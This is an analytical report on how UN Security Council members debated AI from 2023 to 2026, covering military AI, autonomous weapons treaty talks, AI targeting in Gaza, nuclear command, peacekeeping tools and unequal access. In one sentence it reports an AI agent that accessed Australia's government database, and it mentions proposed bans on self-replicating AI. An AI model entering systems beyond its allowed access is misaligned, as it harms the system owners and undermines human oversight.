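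Russia said that the race to outpace rivals in AI could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity. It argued that countries were advancing a technology that was still unknown and uncontrolled, without matching efforts to make it safe for everyone. This differed markedly from 2023, when Polyanskiy said that the hazards were unclear and that experts might need years to assess them. The argument is a good one, because a country that fears falling behind has a reason to skip safety work. But Russia did not offer to slow its own programmes or propose a limit that others could check, and it still wanted bodies other than the Council to handle the subject. At the same meeting, the United States dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation.

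Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said that AI was not artificial, because it possessed only knowledge that people had gained over centuries, and not intelligent, because it "hallucinates all the time". She feared what would happen if such a system controlled weapons, and she agreed with the Secretary-General that AI was an existential threat. An unintelligent system could be such a threat if it were unreliable and in charge of something dangerous, but Bengio had just warned the Council about machines that were too capable. Her claim that AI has only human knowledge is also weaker now that AI has helped to prove theorems that no person had proved before. Her complaint about hallucinations was fair, but a system that hallucinates could still be dangerous if it were right often enough to act on its own.

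Guatemala, which was not a Council member, made the most specific proposal. Its foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, said that the Council could consider red lines against AI that repeatedly improves itself, copies itself without human involvement, or helps to create weapons of mass destruction. Unlike "loss of control", these are abilities that a laboratory can test for before it releases a model. Repeated self-improvement would be difficult to define, because companies already use AI to help build its successors, and anyone drafting a ban would need to specify how much human involvement is enough. Belarus's foreign minister was vaguer, quoting President Lukashenko's warning that AI able to teach itself could "doom humankind" if it spiralled out of control.

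Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that an incident involving AI could easily cause misunderstandings between states, then miscalculation and conflict, and that the Council might have to coordinate the response. This danger is smaller than the others, but it now looks the most realistic. The AI agent that accessed Australia's database in 2026 belonged to a company in an allied country, which made an innocent explanation easier to believe. If an American agent entered a Chinese or Russian government system in the same way, officials there would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

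## How did the argument about military AI change?

In 2023 most speakers treated military AI as a future danger and focused mainly on weapons that attack by themselves. By September 2025 speakers were naming wars in which armies already used AI, often as software that helps people choose targets. The main remedy they proposed was still a treaty on autonomous weapons, which António Guterres had asked governments to conclude by 2026. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva ended without a clear agreement to negotiate one.

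Speakers often mixed up three uses of AI. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets, but a person decides whether to attack. In nuclear command, AI could help detect an incoming missile, advise a leader or transmit orders. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover targeting software as long as a person approved each strike, even if they did so hastily.

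### Autonomous weapons

The treaty that Guterres proposed in 2023 would have banned only lethal weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. It would not have banned many existing weapons. For decades, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and few governments want to give them up. Most supporters of a treaty therefore want to ban weapons that nobody can properly control and restrict the rest.

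In 2023, Malta told the Council that machines could not make the human judgements the law requires, according to the UN Security Council record. Soldiers have to distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions. Ghana objected to autonomous weapons on strategic grounds. It accepted that a state might want them to reduce its own losses, but said that rivals would then build their own to cancel the advantage, as they had with nuclear weapons.

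In December 2024 Guterres repeated his call for a ban and asked for "new prohibitions and restrictions" by 2026. Guyana said that some AI weapons were already permitted to select targets without further human authorisation, and cited reports of drones monitoring and sometimes attacking civilians in the Middle East. It also mentioned AI-piloted fighter jets that had beaten human pilots in simulations, an example Jack Clark of Anthropic had given the Council the year before.

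Guyana did not name a weapon that chose its own targets, and confirmed cases are rare. The best-known possible case is from Libya, where UN experts reported in 2021 that one side had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters. The experts said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that any had killed someone in that mode. In Ukraine, software often steers a drone to its target after jamming has cut its radio link. A person has usually picked the target by then, so these drones fall outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon, though little would have to change for software to pick the target instead.

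Ecuador, Mozambique and Algeria all asked for binding rules in 2024, but the rules they wanted differed in scope. Ecuador wanted a legal framework for the design and use of lethal autonomous systems. Mozambique wanted binding standards for AI in armed conflict generally. Algeria wanted a framework against misuse of military AI that violates international law. Such misuse is already illegal, so a new treaty would have to add something, such as testing before use or a way to investigate violations, but Algeria did not say what it should add.

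Algeria cited the UN convention against cybercrime as proof that governments could still agree on treaties. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because that convention is aimed mostly at criminals, while a treaty on military AI would restrict the armed forces of the governments negotiating it.

Russia opposed new rules. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said it was premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI, because the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva had not even agreed on terminology. By then, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for ten years. The group decides by consensus, so Russia, as a participant, could help prolong the disagreement it cited as a reason to wait. Russia made the same argument in 2025.

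China's position sounded closer to a ban. In 2023 its ambassador said that the world must ensure "autonomous machine killing does not occur". In 2025, according to the United Nations transcript, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted to prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. But China defines such weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by themselves beyond human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all of these features, so China could support a ban on them and still build most of the autonomous weapons that worry other states.

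Some smaller states became less demanding. Malta had wanted a ban in 2023, but in 2024 it asked for consensus in Geneva and "adequate regulation". Ecuador still wanted a binding framework but no longer mentioned prohibition. Neither explained the change, and a short speech can omit a position that a government still holds. In 2025 Portugal, which was not a Council member, strongly supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

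Greece was more open than most about wanting military AI. Its prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, told the Council in 2025 that "malign actors" were racing ahead, so responsible countries had to invest in defensive uses of AI under human oversight. He denied that this was a call for an arms race. His case is persuasive for air defence, where the targets are missiles or drones and people may be too slow to respond. But software that finds an enemy's launchers can help a country strike first as well as defend itself, and a rival cannot see which use is intended, a problem Ghana had warned of two years earlier.

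### Software that proposes targets

Nobody discussed targeting software in any detail at the 2023 meeting. The briefer Yi Zeng came closest to a warning, saying that human control had to be effective and that people working with AI weapons must not suffer "cognitive overload". An operator who receives more recommendations than anyone could check has only nominal control.

By December 2024, the war in Gaza had moved the argument from hypothetical risks to reported uses of military AI. Guterres said algorithms had reportedly already helped make life-and-death decisions, including selecting targets. Slovenia's representative said the risks were "not speculative or distant" and, according to the Security Council record, cited reports that AI was identifying targets in densely populated parts of Gaza, with large numbers of civilian casualties.

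She did not name the reports, but the most detailed had appeared that April in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian publication. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to check each target independently.

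The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. If their account is accurate, the deaths resulted from commanders' decisions as well as from software. The officers said that commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant. A more accurate system would have identified fewer innocent men as militants, but it would not have protected the families and neighbours of those it identified correctly.

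In 2025 Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said that the wars in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine had become testing grounds for new military technology. Guterres had used the phrase "testing grounds" the year before without naming a war. Ukraine and Russia both use AI in drones and to analyse intelligence, and reporters have documented targeting software in Gaza. Both sides in Sudan have used drones heavily, but there is much less public evidence of AI there.

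Pirc Musar also said that armies might use autonomous technology to avoid human responsibility. She told members that soldiers may develop a guilty conscience, but that nobody can beg an algorithm for mercy. This is a strong argument against autonomous weapons. It applies less directly to targeting software, because an officer still approves the strike, though 20 seconds leaves little time to consider whether the strike is right.

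Liechtenstein's representative conflated AI targeting software with fully autonomous weapons. He said that armies increasingly used AI to automate targeting, and that bias in such tools could lead to civilian deaths with no prospect of accountability. He then called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but that ban would not apply to the software he had described. Rules for targeting software would have to specify, for example, how long an officer must spend on a recommendation, what evidence the software must display and what records the army must keep.

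Sierra Leone's foreign minister said there was a clear lack of data on how armies use AI and what effect it has, and asked for a worldwide survey of military uses before governments wrote rules. Such a survey would be difficult because armies keep most of this information secret. The Dutch prime minister said military AI could help reduce collateral damage, and the American representative, Michael Kratsios, promised it would help soldiers make faster and better decisions. Nobody gave figures comparing civilian deaths with and without such systems.

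### Nuclear command

Speakers agreed most widely on the principle that humans should control nuclear weapons. In 2023 Guterres asked governments to accept that this control was essential and should never be withdrawn. Ecuador shared his concern, and Brazil warned against linking nuclear weapons to AI. Yi Zeng said that people should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and American officials had urged China and Russia to do the same. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries cited this at the Council a month later. Antony Blinken said that only humans should control the decision. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that nuclear weapons "must be under the control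 of humans", but the difference in wording probably comes from the English translation of his speech.

The understanding was important because the two governments agreed on very little else about nuclear weapons. But it was a political statement with no means of verification, and it covered only the final decision. A president could make that decision personally and still act on a false warning from a machine. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system registered sunlight as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. That would have been harder to judge if several AI systems had analysed the same faulty data and all recommended retaliation.

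The final document of the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI went further than the Lima understanding. It called for human control over actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. Those actions would include the work of at least some warning and advisory systems. The United States endorsed the document, but China did not.

In September 2025 neither the United States nor China mentioned the Lima understanding in the Council. Guterres repeated that any decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans. Sierra Leone warned about generative AI in nuclear command, and Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, asked nuclear powers to communicate about the use of AI to avoid misreading each other. Later that year the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with the United States and Russia voting against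 it.

### Pakistan's account of its war with India

Asif based his warning on four days of fighting in May 2025. He said that, for the first time, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions and fast "dual capable" cruise missiles against another. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes. A dual-capable missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

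Other reporting supports much of Asif's account. Pakistan's army identified many of the Indian drones as Harops, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, and India has acknowledged using loitering munitions. Indian leaders have praised the performance of the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed with Russia. Many journalists described the fighting as the first drone war between nuclear-armed neighbours. But Asif spoke only of India's actions, while India accused Pakistan of sending 300 to 400 drones across the border in a single night, and Pakistan's army has described flying its own drones over Indian cities.

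Asif's claim about autonomy is weaker. An operator normally watches the Harop's video, chooses the target and can call off the attack. Its Israeli predecessor, the Harpy, can find and attack radars without an operator, but it does this by following their signals, a technique much older than modern AI. The BrahMos uses satellite and inertial navigation and a radar seeker, and India describes it as a conventional weapon. There is no good public evidence that AI chose targets for either weapon in May 2025. The Arms Control Association nevertheless wrote that Asif had "noted" the first such use of autonomous weapons, which makes his claim sound like an established fact.

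AI does seem to have played a part elsewhere in the fighting. In October 2025 an Indian general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, said that the army had used AI to combine intelligence from many sources and help identify threats. If he was right, the conflict is a better example of decision-support systems than of autonomous weapons. Sahni had reason to advertise the army's technology, and nobody outside the army has tested his claims.

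Asif said the lessons were that AI lowers the threshold for using force, leaves less time for decisions and diplomacy, and blurs the boundaries between cyber operations, physical attacks and propaganda.

The fighting offers little support for his point about the threshold. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India began with missiles and bombs, many launched from crewed aircraft. India was willing to risk its pilots, so it did not need drones to make the decision to attack easier. Drones may have made it easier to continue the fighting, since each side could send hundreds without losing anyone.

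Leaders in India and Pakistan do have little time to respond in a crisis, but mainly because the countries are neighbours with fast missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos missile into Pakistan, which had only minutes to work out what it was. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India blamed human error and dismissed three officers. AI could make such a crisis worse by encouraging leaders to respond as fast as machines do. It could also help them recognise an accident sooner, which Asif did not mention.

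Asif's point about blurred boundaries fits the events better. During the fighting, false videos, some made with AI, spread online, and both sides reported cyberattacks. An official who sees a radar fail may not know whether a drone, a hacker or a fault caused it. Asif's lessons are therefore reasonable warnings about future wars, but he presented them as findings from a war in which AI apparently had a limited role.

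Pakistan also had an obvious interest in portraying India as reckless. But its concern about autonomous weapons predated the meetings, and in 2013 it had been the first state to call for a ban on them.

### Resolution 79/239 and the summits

Resolution 79/239, which South Korea and the Netherlands put forward, affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use. It encourages governments to assess the benefits and risks, and asks the Secretary-General to collect their views and report back. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't prohibit anything.

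Korea's ambassador told the Council in December 2024 that 165 states had supported the draft in committee. The full Assembly adopted it a few days later by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Four of the Council's permanent members (China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted in favour, while Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution looked like a promising start because China and the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI, both supported it.

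In mid-2025, Guterres published A/80/78, the report the resolution had requested. It consists mostly of views sent in by governments and organisations. Some saw AI as a way to protect civilians or speed up logistics, while others worried about errors, escalation and biased data. Guterres recommended a dedicated process, open to all UN members, to continue the discussion. At the Council in September, Greece called the report a milestone, and the United Kingdom welcomed it as a chance to build new safeguards.

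On the day of the Korean debate, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain published a separate report, *Responsible by Design*, after 18 months of work. The Netherlands had set up the commission, which had about 20 members, including philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists. The commission wanted armies to consider law and human responsibility when they design and buy a system, instead of adding safeguards after soldiers have started to use it. This approach suits targeting software well, because an officer in a hurry cannot correct a system that does not show how uncertain its results are. The commission could not require armies to follow its advice.

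The General Assembly adopted a second resolution on military AI in December 2025, calling for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. China, France and the United Kingdom again voted in favour, and Russia again voted against. The United States, which had supported the first resolution, joined Russia in voting against the second. American diplomats objected that it could lead towards global governance of AI, the same objection Kratsios had raised at the Council. The resolution still passed easily, but two of the largest military powers had now rejected even non-binding talks.

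Support for the REAIM summits also shrank. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the blueprint in Seoul the next year, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not sign. The texts had become more detailed, which may have put some governments off. Even so, an agreement on military AI that excludes the United States, China and Russia has little influence over the most important armies.

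Russia had criticized these meetings at the Council in 2025. Its representative asked who would decide which uses of AI were "responsible", and complained that most developing countries had not been invited to the Seoul summit. His question was fair, because the word "responsible" can hide disagreements about what an army may do. But he seems to have confused the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, a small meeting mainly about civilian AI, with the military summit that September, in which more than 90 countries took part.

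### The 2026 deadline

Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that he wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "by next year". France agreed with him that no machine should make life-and-death decisions without human control, but its representative said the Geneva talks must continue beyond 2026, which meant France did not expect them to finish on time.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Since 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts had been working on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. It met in March and again from the end of August 2026, and adopted a report at the second session. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*,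 Løvold (2026) called the report heavily watered down. He wrote that the two countries had gradually weakened the text, and that they did so again in November.

The convention's five-yearly review conference then had to decide what would happen next. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, had asked beforehand whether it would be another missed opportunity. The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

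According to Løvold, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol, or additional treaty, by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed alternatives to almost every important word. One draft would mainly have clarified existing law and added new rules only "where necessary".

Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions during the last night. "Protocol" became "instrument", with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the draft contained neither. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its content and legal status open.

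Løvold, who works for Lex International, an organisation that favours a treaty, called the result a failure. It was a failure measured against Guterres's deadline, which expires at the end of December 2026, when his term as Secretary-General also ends. The new mandate is still slightly stronger than the old one, because governments must now work on an instrument rather than only on elements of one. The word "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty, since the UN committee that wrote the cybercrime convention also had a mandate to "elaborate" it. But unlike the Geneva conference, that committee could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

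According to Løvold's account, Russia and the United States both worked to weaken the text, but it was Russia that reportedly refused the last compromise. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted that compromise, since it never had to decide.

Supporters of a treaty could now leave Geneva and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote. Either route would avoid a Russian veto, but it would probably produce a treaty without Russia, the United States or China, none of which joined either earlier ban. Such a treaty might still make autonomous weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use. A treaty can also weaken when its members feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban,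 citing the danger from Russia.

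## What good did states expect AI to do for peace, and is there evidence for it?

States hoped that AI would help the UN predict violence, monitor ceasefires and run its missions more efficiently. The evidence is strongest for the least ambitious uses, such as sorting reports and searching records. Forecasting works fairly well where there has been recent fighting but poorly for new wars. Better information does little good when governments don't want to act on it.

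### What states proposed

In July 2023, António Guterres said AI could identify patterns of violence, monitor ceasefires and strengthen peacekeeping and mediation, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* lists Ghana and Ecuador among the members that then hoped to use AI to spot early signs of conflict. Japan thought AI could make the Council's own decision-making more efficient and transparent.

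Early warning remained the most popular idea. Sierra Leone gave the fullest account in December 2024. According to the UN Security Council record, its ambassador said that software could combine economic indicators, political events and social media trends to predict instability. It could also look for signs of escalation, such as troop movements or interruptions to trade, and then suggest where to send aid or peacekeepers. Guterres said at the same meeting that AI was already identifying food shortages and predicting displacement caused by extreme weather, but would only "soon" be able to spot unrest before it turned violent.

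He also said that AI was already helping to find and clear landmines. Lithuania and Iceland lead a group of countries supporting mine clearance in Ukraine. Lithuania told the Council in 2025 that robotic sensors and vision systems could make the work faster and safer, according to the United Nations transcript. Software can pick out mines lying on the surface in drone photographs, but buried ones are much harder to find. A field is safe only when every mine is gone, so software is more useful for deciding where to search first than for declaring land clear.

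Sierra Leone suggested using AI in peace talks to find misunderstandings and possible areas of agreement, and to gauge the mood of leaders and the public. In 2025, according to the United Nations transcript, Slovenia's president proposed that UN missions use AI to translate, summarise field reports, plan routes and merge overlapping information. Singapore suggested using it to choose patrol routes.

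Denmark described a system for monitoring ceasefires, and Yemen wanted AI to track illicit arms and violations of its own ceasefire. France and Guyana wanted AI to help enforce sanctions, and Guyana said some parties were already using AI to evade sanctions. The Philippines wanted AI to help monitor sanctions, and wanted strong oversight of any use of AI in peacekeeping.

The proposals became more precise over time. France, which spoke at all three meetings, talked in general terms about better decisions and humanitarian work in 2023, but by 2025 it was naming a UN platform, Unite Aware, and tasks such as training and measuring performance. Britain's proposals, however, became less precise. Its ambassador offered a study of AI in peacekeeping in 2024, whereas in 2025 David Lammy promised "ultra-accurate real-time sentiment analysis" and "ultra-early warning systems", according to the UK government's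 *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*. No member said at either of the later meetings how accurate such systems were or what they would cost.

### How well can software forecast a war?

A forecasting system starts with a table of past cases, typically with one row for each country and month. Each row records what an analyst could have known at the time, such as recent deaths in fighting, average income, wars in neighbouring countries and the topics in the news. It also records whether conflict broke out within a fixed period afterwards. The software identifies which combinations tended to come before an outbreak, and researchers then test it on later years that were not used to train it. It produces a probability for each country, and somebody has to decide how high a probability counts as an alarm.

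In 2010 the political scientist Jack Goldstone and colleagues described a model that used only a few facts about each country, above all its type of government. It distinguished countries heading for instability from those that stayed stable with more than 80 per cent accuracy, two years ahead. They built it by comparing unstable countries with a sample of stable ones. Outbreaks of instability are much rarer in the world as a whole than in that comparison, so the accuracy figure doesn't show what share of the model's warnings would be right in everyday use.

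In a 2022 article, the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh studied what they called the "hard problem" of prediction, which is forecasting violence in countries that have been peaceful for years. Recent violence is the best single sign of more violence, so it is fairly easy to warn about a country that has just been at war. Peaceful countries lack that sign. Mueller and Rauh used software to sort more than four million newspaper articles by topic and found that changes in news coverage improved forecasts for these countries. Those forecasts were still much less precise than the ones for countries with recent fighting.

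An example with invented figures shows why rare events are hard to predict reliably. Suppose conflict breaks out in 2 of every 100 cases, and a system catches 80 per cent of outbreaks but wrongly flags 10 per cent of cases without conflict. In 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

| | Conflict breaks out | Stays quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
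| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14 per cent, are correct. If conflict broke out in 20 of every 100 cases instead, as it might among countries with recent wars, two out of three of the same system's alarms would be correct. A government that knows only that a system "catches 80 per cent of outbreaks" can't tell how often its alarms will be correct.

An alarm that is right 14 per cent of the time still has some value, because the risk is seven times the average. That could justify sending an envoy or asking an analyst to look more closely, but hardly deploying troops. It's also difficult to measure the accuracy of a system that people act on, because an alarm looks false if an envoy prevents the war.

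Today's language models could probably improve on these results, since they can process far more local news in far more languages than the software of 2022. But wars would still be hard to predict, because they are rare and some begin with a decision that only a few people know about in advance.

Early warning is risky because a government that wants to crush unrest could use the same systems as the UN to detect it. *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding* (2025), the International Panel on the Information Environment's review of more than 600 articles, found that people use AI to monitor conflict risks and support peace dialogues, but also to expand repression and spy on civilians. Sierra Leone's proposal to analyse social media and the public mood would need strict rules on who sees the results.

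A correct warning may also fail to prevent violence. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. Headquarters refused him permission to seize the weapons, and the genocide began three months later. Dallaire had specific, local information of a kind that forecasting systems rarely provide.

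### Watching a ceasefire line

Monitoring a ceasefire is easier for AI than forecasting, because the software has to recognise what is already there. Denmark told the Council that AI could process data from satellites, drones and sensors in real time, track troops, vehicles and artillery, and issue automatic alerts. UN staff would no longer have to wait for a written report.

Such a system needs a map of the agreement's rules, such as no artillery within 15 kilometres of the line. Satellites photograph the whole area at intervals, drones inspect particular places more closely, and cameras, radar or microphones on the ground monitor it between flights. Software compares each new image with earlier ones and labels what has changed. If it finds a howitzer inside the forbidden zone, it sends an alert with the place and time. A UN officer then checks the image and sends a patrol or telephones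 both sides.

The software may misidentify a tractor as an armoured vehicle, and armies can use decoys or jam a drone's signals. It is also much better at detecting a gun than at determining why the gun is there. Two armies may agree that a shell landed in a village but disagree about who fired it or which side fired first.

UN missions already use much of the equipment. The Council approved surveillance drones for the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2013, partly to watch for fighters and weapons crossing the eastern border. Security Council Report notes that missions have since used drones to track intrusions into buffer zones and to see places too dangerous for patrols. AI would mainly help by sorting through more pictures than staff can look at.

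But the UN needs the host government's cooperation to use this equipment. In a 2021 debate on technology in peacekeeping, China said that missions should consult host countries before using it for surveillance. A government that is breaking a ceasefire has reason to object. Missions also need people who can respond to an alert, and in October 2025 the UN announced that it would have to send home about a quarter of its peacekeepers because it was short of money.

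### What UN missions use

In 2014 an expert panel found UN peacekeeping "well behind the curve" in its use of technology. Missions have since acquired a good deal of software, though much of it organises information without advanced AI. The table shows the situation in March 2026, according to Security Council Report.

| Tool | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Stores incidents and events that staff enter, and shows where they cluster | Introduced in 2015 |
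| Unite Aware | Puts incident reports, patrol plans, images, sensor data and video on one map | First tested in the Central African Republic in 2019; in daily use in Cyprus |
| MAIE | Searches online discussion for harmful stories and fake activity | In use |
| Unite Wave | Analyses FM radio in dozens of local languages for misinformation and hate speech | In use |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Helps office staff write and find information | Trial at two UN departments |
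| AI agents for missions | Search past records in Cyprus; support analysis in the Central African Republic | In development |

Unite Aware, the platform that France named, is essentially a shared map. Staff in Cyprus use it every day and have added a module for managing the buffer zone, which is good evidence that they find it useful. But the buffer zone has been fairly calm for decades, so success there is weak evidence of how well the platform would work during heavy fighting. Adding AI to Unite Aware was still only under discussion in early 2026.

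These systems also depend on the data people enter. If one base reports every gunshot and another reports only deaths, the first will look more dangerous on the map, and software trained on the records will treat the difference in reporting as a difference in violence. Security Council Report stresses that the data must be timely and consistent, and that a mission's leaders must know how to use it.

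Unite Wave may be the most promising of the tools, because radio reaches many people who are not online and no mission could employ enough listeners to follow every station. But AI is weaker in languages other than English, as Choi described, and missions often serve places where people speak languages with little written text for a model to learn from. A mistranslated joke could be reported as incitement, so someone who speaks the language still has to check.

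Switzerland was one of two governments that told the Council in 2024 about their own contributions. It had worked with DiploFoundation, a Geneva organisation, on an AI tool for searching and analysing the records of ten Council meetings. The tool focused on the New Agenda for Peace, a set of proposals that Guterres published in 2023. It could save time for a small delegation, but one diligent diplomat could read ten records in a few days. A version covering all the Council's meetings since 1946 would better demonstrate the tool's usefulness.

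Speaking for Britain, Kariuki said in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* that the UN's Department of Peace Operations had asked Britain to write a paper on possible uses of AI in peacekeeping. He expected AI to improve how missions collect and analyse data and make decisions. Lammy did not mention the paper when he spoke to the Council nine months later.

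### Can better information make peace?

In 2025, Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, accepted that AI could help people detect, prevent and manage conflicts, and could locate displaced people after a disaster. But he said it could not resolve conflicts on its own, because peace is "ultimately a human process" that depends on trust, justice and political will. Russia had said something similar in the 2021 debate, when it called overcoming political tensions the "alpha and omega" of peacekeeping.

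Libya offers some support for this view. From 2020 the UN mission there held online "digital dialogues", each with more than 1,000 people. Participants answered questions in their own words and reacted to one another's answers, while software estimated how widely people shared each opinion. This quickly showed mediators the views of people well beyond the usual negotiators, including women, whom peace talks often exclude. The dialogues were among the few uses of AI in mediation that the UN had tried. Yet Libya's rival leaders could not agree on the rules for the national elections planned for December 2021, and the elections did not take place.

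The history of sanctions on North Korea is similar. For years a UN panel of experts documented the country's thefts of money through cyberattacks, with estimates above a billion dollars in some reporting periods. In May 2022 thirteen Council members voted for a resolution that would have tightened the sanctions, but China and Russia vetoed it. In March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the panel itself. AI could have found more evasion, perhaps by comparing satellite images of ships with the positions they reported, but it would not have changed either vote. AI might be more useful to banks and customs officers, who can stop a payment or a cargo without asking the Council.

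Monitoring has worked when both sides wanted it to. From 1976, under an agreement between Egypt and Israel, American civilians watched two mountain passes in the Sinai desert with sensors that detected sound and vibration. The sensors helped each government see that the other was keeping its word, and the two signed a peace treaty in 1979. In eastern Ukraine, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had far better technology, including drones, cameras and acoustic sensors, and recorded hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations in 2017 alone. But the fighting continued, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

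## How did the argument about unequal access to AI change?

At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, several developing countries worried that AI would leave them further behind, and Mozambique said this could threaten peace. By 2025 African members were describing the gap in terms of sovereignty, dependence and colonial history. China and Russia complained separately that Western restrictions on technology were themselves the danger. There is good evidence for the gap but much weaker evidence that it causes wars. In early 2026 the UN was still looking for money to close the gap.

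### From development to sovereignty

Most developing members mentioned access only briefly in July 2023. Ecuador wanted to bridge the digital divide, and the United Arab Emirates warned that rigid rules would hold back emerging economies. Brazil's only mention of inequality came in a paragraph that its ambassador said ChatGPT had written. On peacekeeping, Gabon said the benefits of AI would disappear when international forces left unless local communities had made the technology their own, according to the United Nations record.

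Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, went further, saying that AI could become a source of conflict by reinforcing global inequalities in data, computing power, electricity and skills. He proposed a global pact under which advanced countries would share their knowledge. But he made the link to conflict only in his conclusion, after discussing existential risk and privacy, and no other African member took it up.

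In December 2024 Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, listed the AI divide first among three challenges. He said it was "about sovereignty itself" and the right of nations to chart their own course. He didn't explain how a country without AI would lose its sovereignty, but a government that runs its services on foreign software depends on companies that must obey foreign laws. An example came from outside Africa five months later, when the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, but the court decided that year to move to European software.

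Guyana and Sierra Leone both supported a global AI fund, which the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had recommended that September. Guyana said that small developing states in particular might otherwise miss the benefits of AI. According to the UN Security Council record, Sierra Leone wanted help building local expertise, laws and institutions as well as acquiring technology.

In September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, used the phrase "digital colonialism" to mean that outsiders too often control technology and data that affect African communities. Nine months earlier, Russia's Vasily Nebenzia had warned of "new forms of colonialism" in AI and blamed the West. Mohamud named no country. Africa also depends on Chinese technology. Huawei built much of the continent's mobile network, and in 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built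 headquarters had been sending data to Shanghai every night, which China denied.

Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones. He gave no examples, but he may have been thinking of neighbouring Libya, where UN experts reported the possible use of autonomous drones. A clearer civilian case is Kenya, where a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI offered people cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes. The government suspended the project in 2023, and in 2025 a court ordered the company to delete the data.

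Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, said that Africa had suffered after every critical invention. He cited the ships that carried Africans into slavery and the gunpowder that "decimated" them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and called the subject of AI "quite visceral" for Africans. In the transcript, he blames "naval technology" for slavery. The United Nations press summary has "novel technology", which is almost certainly a mistake, because he was describing transport across the sea.

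Sierra Leone and Algeria were the two African members that spoke at both later meetings, and Sierra Leone clearly hardened its position. In 2024 it mainly wanted help for developing countries, but in 2025 it also wanted a global framework to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies". Algeria's language became sharper too, but its argument about security became less direct. Attaf discussed sovereignty mostly in relation to cyberattacks and protecting data, and described equal access as a concern "purely related to development".

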